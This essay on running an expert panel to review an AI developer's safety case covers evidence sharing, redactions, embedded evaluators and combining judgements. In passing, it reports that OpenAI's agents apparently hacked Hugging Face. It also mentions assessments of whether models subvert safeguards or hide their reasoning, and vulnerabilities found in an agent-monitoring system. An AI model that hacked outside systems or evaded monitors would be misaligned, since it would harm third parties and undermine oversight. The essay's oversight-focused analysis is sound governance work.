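Some claims depend on others. Repeat runs are weak evidence for claim 3 if the model holds back every time, so claim 3 depends on claim 4. Apollo Research's current assessment at OpenAI has a similar structure, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests fail to elicit subversion, that models have never attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Finding no attempts during internal use is reassuring only if somebody would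 have noticed one.

The developer's argument works only if all five claims are true. Suppose the panel thinks each is 90% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50%, when no two claims fail together, to 90%, when they all fail together. The probability that the model is below the threshold is at least as high as the chance that all five claims are true, because the model could be weak even if the developer's test was flawed. But a panel member can find every claim fairly convincing and still reasonably doubt the argument as a whole.

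Nine people can handle about five claims in three weeks. With 30 claims, they would spend much of their time deciding which claim each document belongs under. The safety-case specialist should still read the evidence for all five, because some of it bears on more than one claim. An example is a transcript in which a tool crashes just after the model mentions being in a test.

### The 15 working days

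Confidentiality agreements, redaction rules and access terms need to be in place before the first day. Negotiating them can easily take longer than the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), suggests contract templates and a liaison inside the company, and both would save time for a panel too.

| Working day | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the reading of the threshold and the five claims, open the evidence file, start the repeat runs |
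| 2–6 | Read the evidence and send written questions, with no new questions after day 5 |
| 7 | Add the results of the repeat runs, then record separate judgements on each claim |
| 8–11 | Deliberate on the claims that divide the panel |
| 12 | Draft the conclusion and record final judgements |
| 13 | Developer checks facts and proposes redactions |
| 14 | Settle the redactions and any dissents |
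| 15 | Deliver the report |

The two institutes' repeat runs have the least slack in the schedule, because even a two-day delay in getting access to the model would push the results into the time for deliberation. The developer's answers to reviewers' questions are the other likely bottleneck. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of a single risk report. Nine reviewers could send several times as many, so the convener's staff should merge duplicates and get the developer to promise answers within one working day.

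### When members hold different facts

Nine people from five institutions will probably not all see the same evidence. The independent evaluator may already have a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The government institute may hold classified results, while the university members have signed only the panel's own agreement. Each member may then know something they are not free to tell the others.

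Suppose the test engineer has seen crash logs, under the evaluator's agreement, showing that 9 of the model's 32 failures happened because a tool crashed. The elicitation specialist knows from a confidential government test that the model solves 5 of the other failed tasks when it has better tools. The engineer's fact alone could raise the score from 8 to 17, if the model would have solved all 9 crashed tasks. The specialist's fact alone raises it to 13. Both scores are below the warning line of 20, but together the two facts could raise the score to 22.

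Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only when members combine what they separately know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Garold Stasser and William Titus, 1985) showed how badly groups handle one. Groups of four students were asked to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 listed traits: eight good, four neutral and four bad for candidate A, and four good, eight neutral and four bad for each of B and C. When every student read all the traits, 67% of students preferred A before the discussion and 83% of the groups chose A.

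In a second version, each student read only ten traits per candidate. Each saw all four of A's bad traits but only two of A's eight good ones, and all four of B's good traits but only one of B's four bad ones. Together, each group of four still had the complete list. Before the discussion, 25% of the students preferred A and 61% preferred B. The discussion should have corrected this, but only 24% of the groups chose A, and 71% chose B. In a third version, the students' initial support was split between B and C, but this disagreement did not lead them to the missing facts, and just 12% of the groups chose A.

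Later experiments found much the same. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts by two standard deviations, a very large margin for this kind of research. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts tended to decide better.

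These were mostly laboratory groups working on invented cases, and a transcript analyst whose job on the panel is to report on transcripts has a much stronger reason to speak up than a student with a list of traits. Even so, simple arithmetic favours shared facts. Suppose k members know a fact, and each mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. Each stays silent about it with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one member raises it is therefore

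1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.2, the panel has an 87% chance of hearing a fact that all nine members know, a 49% chance of hearing one that three know, and a 20% chance of hearing one that only one knows. In the example, the panel needs two facts, each known to only one member, so the chance of hearing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Confidentiality makes this worse than in the experiments, where the students were free to mention anything they had read. If an agreement forbids a member from mentioning a fact, p is zero. A good chair can raise p by drawing out facts that members are free to share, but can do little about a legal obligation.

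The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could leave readers with different views of the same model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as having sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A panel member with only the public version would have thought the model was clearly below the threshold, without knowing that it was a close call.

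### Ways to share the evidence, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a common evidence file that all nine members can open from the first day. It raises k from one to nine for every fact in it. But a long file also lowers p, because members' attention is spread over more facts. At two minutes a page, a 3,000-page file would take 100 hours to read. If p fell to 0.05, a fact known to all nine would have only a 37% chance of coming up. The convener's staff should therefore write a short summary for each claim, with links to the documents behind it. This takes staff time and gives the summary writers some influence over what the panel notices.

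A common file is also only as secure as the least secure institution with a copy. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. With five institutions involved, it is safer to keep the file on one system and block downloads.

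Confidential information often leaks in conversation. METR (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, from public to siloed within the organisation. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they log slips and near-misses. METR also warns staff against naming a confidential project in a calendar entry, which a meeting-room display might show, and against betting on public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside knowledge. A nine-member panel could adopt most of these habits after an hour's briefing.

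Listing who holds what evidence is easier than sharing the evidence itself. Each member states the kind of material they have, such as "crash logs" or "government test results", without revealing the contents. The others then know whom to ask, and the convener knows which permissions to seek. But even a blank entry can reveal information. METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. All members should therefore fill in the same form, organised by topic, and only the convener's staff should see which entries are blank.

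A reading room on the developer's premises, which the Illinois audit law allows, is a reasonable way to handle full transcripts and details of safeguards. If all nine members spend two days there, the visit uses 18 of the panel's 135 person-days, plus travel. Limits on note-taking would make it harder to discuss the documents later, and a developer that runs the room can see which documents worry the reviewers. The panel should at least be free to take notes that stay in a locked cabinet or on a secure machine until the review ends.

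Some evidence may be too sensitive for the whole panel. A subgroup of two or three members with the right clearance can read it and report to the others, as on the EU panel, but the remaining members can't check the subgroup's reading. The subgroup would reduce this problem by writing a statement for each claim, for example that it has seen evidence outside the common file and that this evidence makes claim 3 less likely. The subgroup should come from at least two institutions, so that no employer's view goes unchallenged.

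Finally, the panel should record all questions to the developer and all answers in a written log that every member can read. Otherwise, something an engineer tells the statistician on a call becomes another fact that only one person knows. But written answers are slower and more guarded, especially if the company's lawyers check them. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The panel should also use interviews, but a staff member should attend each one and add a note to the log the same day.

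In the example, the convener asks the developer on day 1 to release the test engineer from the evaluator's agreement for this review. The developer can do so quickly because it owns the information, and the crash logs go into the common file. The government institute won't release its test results, but it lets the elicitation specialist help choose the tools for the repeat runs. Those runs show that the model can solve the 5 extra tasks, so all nine members can now discuss the finding without relying on the confidential test. This approach takes computing time and works only if the specialist's choice of tools doesn't reveal anything secret.

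### Who controls what reviewers can publish

Even if panelists share all their evidence with each other, their readers can still face a hidden profile if the developer removes the decisive evidence before publication. METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026, with different controls on what it could tell the public.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made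 minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in these terms. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the disclosure of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

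Silent exit probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to try something new. But it also means readers can't tell from a finished report whether another company withdrew when the findings became uncomfortable. Silent exit would be much worse for a panel reviewing one developer, because the whole review could disappear. The convener of the example panel should therefore publish the question, the members' names and the delivery date before the evidence arrives, so that outsiders would notice if the developer withdrew.

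A panel that compares several developers could follow the example of the private reports and let each developer check the facts in its own section without seeing its competitors' secrets. Only the panel would see all the sections, so its reviewers would need strict rules about carrying information from one company to another. METR also tried to avoid inviting prominent comparisons between the companies, which made cooperation easier but left out information many readers would want.

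For its deep-access study at Anthropic, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. Its account, which thezvi quotes at length, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small number of relevant items that it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

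METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

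Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster development by competitors would add to the risk that METR was studying. But it is also very convenient for the company, and readers can't judge how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor. A second reviewer with access to the full report could check this without publishing anything, which is a good argument for having more than one institution on a panel.

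The study also gives a reason for caution about partial access. As METR received more detailed information, it changed its view several times about possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data. A panel that stopped after the first batch of documents might have confidently reached a conclusion that the next batch would have overturned. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold something give the evaluator their specific reason. The panel can then mark the affected claim as less certain.

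### Reviewers on site

Charnock and colleagues also describe embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually while working in its offices. This can be more secure than sending files to outsiders, because the evaluators work on systems that the company controls. They can also follow up unexpected findings more easily. But they may come across secrets unrelated to their question, so the company may want to supervise them, limit what they take away and restrict where they can work next.

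In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even on site, they did not have enough access or time. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

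A separate pilot examined OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both were accompanied by OpenAI staff and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Under such terms, readers cannot tell whether a short summary reflects modest findings or heavy cuts.

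METR's terms improved in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that Anthropic had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

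OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

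The example panel can't embed nine people in three weeks, but it could send the transcript analyst and the test engineer to the developer's office for days 2 to 6. There they could search the full transcripts and ask engineers about the crashes. Both work for the same evaluator, so the statistician should join them for at least a day. The panel's agreement should copy the better terms by listing the categories the developer may redact, letting the panel state how much each claim depends on redacted evidence, and ruling out redactions that only spare the developer embarrassment.

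### Staff who talk to reviewers

Reviewers often learn the most from a company's own engineers, who may take a personal risk by talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told in the exit call that he had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual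 property.

OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and said the company remained committed to working with outside assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. In either case, the dispute could discourage other employees from speaking openly, because staff who are unsure what they may share will tend to share less than the policies allow.

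A convener can make that line clearer before the first interview. In the example, the developer signs a one-page authorisation listing the engineers who may speak to the panel and the topics they may discuss, and promises not to punish anyone for an honest answer on those topics. If an engineer is unsure whether they may answer a question, the question is logged and a named manager decides. The record of what staff were free to share also protects the company. But an engineer may not want a manager to know about a doubt. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and the panel should ask for some without a manager present.

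Anthropic has taken a more open approach with METR. It encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter about publication. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

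An attestation rule protects readers from rumours spread by the developer's staff, but it also lets the developer delay disclosing an awkward fact. The example panel could accept the rule if the developer has to answer each request within two working days. Suppose an engineer mentions on day 4 that an earlier version of the model solved 14 of the 40 tasks. The panel asks the developer to confirm this and to provide the old test records. If the developer has done neither by day 6, all nine members read about the remark and the unmet requests in the question log before they record their judgements.

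## Collecting separate judgements before discussion

On day 7, with the repeat runs in the evidence file, each of the nine members fills in a form alone. Members give the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and the probability that each of the developer's five claims is true, with a few sentences explaining each number. They send their forms to the convener's staff, who share no answers until all nine forms are in.

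The staff are strict about this because a member can't forget a colleague's number after hearing it. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people follow others partly because they assume the others know more, and partly because they are uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. Both reasons could apply here. The statistician will sensibly defer to the intrusion specialist about intrusion, but might also defer about repeated attempts, which the statistician understands better than anyone else on the panel.

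The written reasons matter as much as the numbers. They bring out facts that only one member has noticed, and they show whether two members who both wrote 20% agree. Giving more distinct reasons may also be a sign of a better judgement. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021), people who gave more distinct reasons tended to predict more accurately which social science findings would replicate. They may have known more to begin with, but even then the reasons help readers see who knows what.

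### What nine judgements are worth

The earlier estimate of what nine similar members are worth comes from the variance of their average. If each of n members' errors has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, that variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which comes to

s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the equivalent number of independent judges, which is about 2.6 for nine members when ρ is 0.3. If the nine talked first and this raised ρ to 0.6, the number would fall to about 1.6.

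The formula also works with unequal correlations if you use the average over all pairs. The example panel has 36 pairs of members, 4 of which share an employer. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.6 and everyone else's 0.2, the average is 0.24, and the nine members are worth 3.0 independent judges. They would be worth 3.5 if colleagues' errors also had a correlation of 0.2. Sharing a test has a larger effect than sharing an employer, because all 36 pairs have read the results of the same 40 tasks. If that raised every correlation by another 0.2, the nine would be worth only 2.0. These correlations are invented, but they suggest that the convener's limit of two members per institution addresses the smaller of the two problems.

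The common evidence file also makes members' errors more alike. It is usually still worth having because it reduces each member's own error. The convener can limit this effect by including results from more than one source, such as the two institutes' repeat runs, and by asking some members to read the transcripts before the scores.

Averaging would not remove an error that all nine share. The usual case for averaging assumes that people are right on average and that their errors are uncorrelated or cancel out (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*).

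### Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

The Delphi method is the oldest of several established methods that collect separate judgements before people exchange views. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The facilitator then returns a summary of the answers without names, and the experts revise their own. This repeats until the answers settle or time runs out, and the facilitator then combines the final answers, usually with equal weights. *BARD* (2020) points out that a forceful or senior person has less influence because the experts never meet. Anonymity is weaker on a panel of nine specialists, though, because members will guess who wrote an answer from its subject matter.

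In the nominal group technique, members sit in the same room and begin by writing down their ideas silently and alone. The technique is called "nominal" because they are a group in name only while they write. They then read out their ideas one at a time while the facilitator lists them. The group discusses the list, mainly to clarify it, and members finish by rating or ranking the items privately.

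The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi with a full discussion between two rounds of estimates. Experts investigate the question and record a private estimate. A facilitator shows them everyone's estimates without names, and they discuss the differences. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this protocol for AI and states that experts don't have to reach consensus, or even change their first estimate.

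Under IDEA, each expert usually gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. On day 6, before the repeat runs come in, the statistician might predict that the model will solve 18 of the 40 tasks, with a range of 10 to 26 and 60% confidence. To make members' ranges comparable, the staff convert them all to 80% confidence. For the statistician, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 29. The statistician can check the prediction against the results a day later.

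A range makes less sense for the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, because it isn't clear what "between 10% and 40%" means for something that is either true or false. Hanea and colleagues mention this criticism, although many researchers think asking for a range still improves the best guess. The example panel asks for ranges only on things it can count. People also answer short forms more carefully. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts were each asked for 50 sets of estimates on a single ransomware scenario, while the example panel's form needs six probabilities.

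### How the methods have done in tests

The early experiments on Delphi had mixed results. In 1969 Dalkey reported that anonymous feedback usually made group estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. But when Gustafson and colleagues compared individuals, open discussion, Delphi and nominal groups in 1973, the nominal groups did best and Delphi did worst. A year later, Van de Ven and Delbecq found that Delphi and nominal groups both produced more ideas than open discussion. That result is only modestly encouraging, because a panel needs a sound conclusion more than a long list of ideas.

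In *The impacts of Delphi communication structure*, Cho (2003) tested Delphi in online teams of 5–6 and 10–12 people who contributed at different times. The Delphi teams came up with more ideas than the unstructured ones, partly because members took part more equally. The quality of the written reports seemed to depend more on informal leadership by the teams' coordinators. Since the example panel has to deliver a report, it probably needs both Delphi's structure and a coordinator who leads informally.

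*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed test of IDEA. The researchers asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, and could later check 13 of them. The participants worked remotely in eight groups for five weeks. The median individual's error score was 0.042 before discussion. Averaging within groups reduced the error to 0.031, and discussion and a second round reduced it to 0.027.

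Averaging produced most of the improvement and took the researchers far less time than the ten days of discussion. After discussion, the typical group improved on only 52% of the questions where its average changed, which is close to chance. The study also had no comparison group that made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from participants reconsidering their answers. Discussion did catch mistakes. One participant realised that their estimate of 60 for a starfish density was an error and changed it to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14.

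No method is clearly best. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five protocols for healthcare decisions, including IDEA and modified Delphi, because health agencies had no prescriptive guidance to follow. IDEA is a reasonable choice for the example panel because it keeps the first judgements separate, doesn't push members towards consensus and can be run remotely.

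### Panels that agree internally and disagree with each other

RAND used its online system, ExpertLens, to give the same question to several expert panels at once, which is rarely done. According to *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011), 119 health professionals and researchers agreed to help define "continuous quality improvement", an approach to running health services. The study team divided them at random into four panels of 19, 21, 39 and 40 people. In the first week, members rated how important 11 features were to the definition. In the second, they saw the median and spread of their panel's ratings and could discuss the results anonymously on an unmoderated message board. In the third, they rated the features again.

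Disagreement within the panels decreased on 36 of 43 judgements. Agreement between the four panels was still only what researchers conventionally call "fair", with a kappa of 0.36 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). By the end, all four panels agreed on only 5 of the 11 features, judging three important and two not important.

Before the discussion, the panels had agreed about seven features. Agreement therefore grew within each panel but fell slightly between panels. A change of two features could easily be chance, and a definition has no right answer to check against, so the study can't show whether anyone became more accurate. But panel members would have seen only the growing agreement within their own panel.

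Participation was good for a group of unpaid volunteers. Of the 119, 77% completed the first week and 66% completed the third, though only 62% of those who gave first ratings posted in the discussion. A similar dropout rate would reduce a panel of nine to six, which is a strong argument for paying members and getting their employers to release them for the work.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a small workshop on AI and malware, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest test task the model could solve. The assumed chance without AI was 25%. The organisers split colleagues from the same organisation between two groups and gave both groups the same material.

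For the easiest task, everyone's final estimate was between 25.5% and 30%. By the hardest task, after several short discussions, three members of one group estimated 70–75%, while two members of the other both estimated 38%. The first group had come to see the hard tasks as close to real malware development. The second had decided they were too tidy to reveal much about it. With only five people left, the gap may just reflect who was in which group. But if all five had been in one group, they might have settled on a single number without anyone knowing how much it depended on an argument about whether the test was realistic.

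The organisers also had to discard the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Others were unsure whether the model could solve a task once or every time. The example panel has already agreed on how to interpret its threshold, but its staff should still look for misunderstandings in the written reasons before they calculate any averages.

### Whether discussion makes estimates more accurate

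Discussion can make a panel's members more accurate on average without improving the panel's estimate. Suppose two members guess that a model will solve 10 and 30 tasks, and it solves 26. The panel's estimate, the mean of the two guesses, is 20, which is 6 too low. If the members talk and both settle on 20, their errors change from 16 and 4 to 6 and 6. Their average squared error falls from 136 to 36, but the panel's estimate is still 6 too low. In general, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates around it, so discussion that only reduces the variance doesn't make the panel's estimate more accurate.

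Experiments that measure individual improvement are therefore easy to overrate. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions in pictures and could revise their answers after seeing the others'. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second. Simply moving towards the middle could explain much of that improvement. Nearly all of it came in the first revision, so a panel short of time would lose little accuracy by stopping there.

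Social influence can also harm a group that starts with a shared bias. People who see each other's answers tend to bunch more tightly around the wrong value, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that this can look like agreement. Recruiting people with different views doesn't necessarily protect a panel. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* describes an experiment in which groups of five discussed the prices of unfamiliar paintings, and diverse first opinions led to more herding.

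Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments to explain why some studies find that influence helps groups and others find that it hurts them. The 2,885 participants, in 99 groups, answered trivia questions, estimated quantities in pictures and made economic forecasts. The effect of influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed. When most people guessed low and a few guessed enormously high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a plain average gives the very high guesses too much weight. Equal influence worked better when the first estimates were spread evenly around the middle.

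In their model, the group's final answer is

ω × (the leader's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the plain average),

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when only the leader counts. If the members' errors are independent and equally large, the variance of this answer is s²(ω² + (1 − ω²)/n). With nine members and ω at one third, they are worth only about 4.8 independent judges instead of nine. A persuasive chair could have that much influence without intending it.

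A panel that estimates probabilities is probably closer to the case where equal influence works better, because nobody can give an answer above 100%. However, the experiments used questions with numerical answers, and the participants were not weighing a developer's argument. On a real panel, the best reason to talk is that somebody knows something the others don't. The example panel therefore asks members who change their estimates on day 12 to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If five members move towards the middle and none can name one, the report should give more weight to their first estimates.

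### Four months of written debate

Members who disagree strongly may not change their views at all. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade each other, and could earn money for doing so. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

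Neither side moved the other much in four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. A few comments aren't enough to establish which explanation is right, but a panel with four days to deliberate needs replies much sooner than that.

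Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. When AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The same burst of progress lay behind all four misses, so they are not really separate failures, but they are a serious warning to panels that rely on a general sense of how fast AI is moving.

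The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The example panel's staff should therefore add a chart of how the developer's last few models scored on the same tasks, so that members can compare their own judgements with the trend. Short-term accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, so the results so far don't show which side to believe about extinction.

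### How the AI Safety Index combines grades

One existing panel on AI companies collects separate judgements but does not go on to discuss them. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The reviewers received this evidence on 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in each area they covered, with the option to add reasons and recommendations.

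The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averages the six areas. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (an F). The published method doesn't include a stage for reviewers to discuss their grades, and the individual grades stay confidential.

This is quick, and it lets reviewers be blunt about companies they may have to deal with. But averaging the grades hides disagreement. If two reviewers give a company an A and two give it an F, it gets a C, the same as if all four had thought it mediocre. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so two who agree on every fact can still give different grades. Not every reviewer grades every area, so a low average in one area may partly reflect stricter graders. It is therefore safer to compare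 companies within an area than to compare areas.

All seven reviewers also work from the same evidence sheets, so a mistake there would affect every grade. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims about themselves. These weaknesses matter less for an index that compares nine companies twice a year than for a panel judging a single claim. The example panel could keep the forms confidential and still publish the spread of its members' numbers without names.

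### Combining the nine probabilities

The members return their forms on day 7. Their probabilities that the model has crossed the threshold are 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45 and 60%.

The mean is 24%. The median, the fifth of the nine numbers in order, is 20%. For the geometric mean of odds, the staff turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the nine odds together, take the ninth root, and turn the result back into a probability. This also gives 20%. The method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Hanea and colleagues report that it has done better than other standard methods in earlier research.

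The three methods react differently when one member takes an extreme view.

| First-round probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Highest changes from 60% to 95% | 28% | 20% | 25% |
| Lowest changes from 5% to 0.1% | 23% | 20% | 14% |

The two highest estimates pull up the mean, which obscures the fact that six of the nine members are at 20% or below. The median doesn't show how worried the most worried member is, since it would stay at 20% even if that member were certain. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to estimates near 0% or 100%. If one member writes 0.1% instead of 5%, the panel's figure falls by six points, and if one writes 0%, it falls to zero whatever the other eight think. The staff should therefore not accept 0% or 100%.

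Some researchers also push an average further towards 0% or 100%, because averages of good forecasts tend to be too cautious. Hanea and colleagues did this with a formula they tuned on questions with known answers. The version they used for replication forecasts would turn the example panel's 24% into about 2%. Such a correction makes sense when people have separate evidence for the same conclusion, but the nine panel members have mostly read the same file.

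The panel also has no good basis for giving some members more weight. Setting reliable weights for probabilities requires many test questions with known answers, and the panel has only one, the prediction about the repeat runs. Reputation is a poor substitute. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and the women's 81%.

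Any rule for turning the members' numbers into a verdict should be set before the forms come back. The example panel uses the median as its headline figure and lists all nine numbers beside it. The list doesn't show why one member wrote 5% and another 60%, so the staff next look at the members' reasons.

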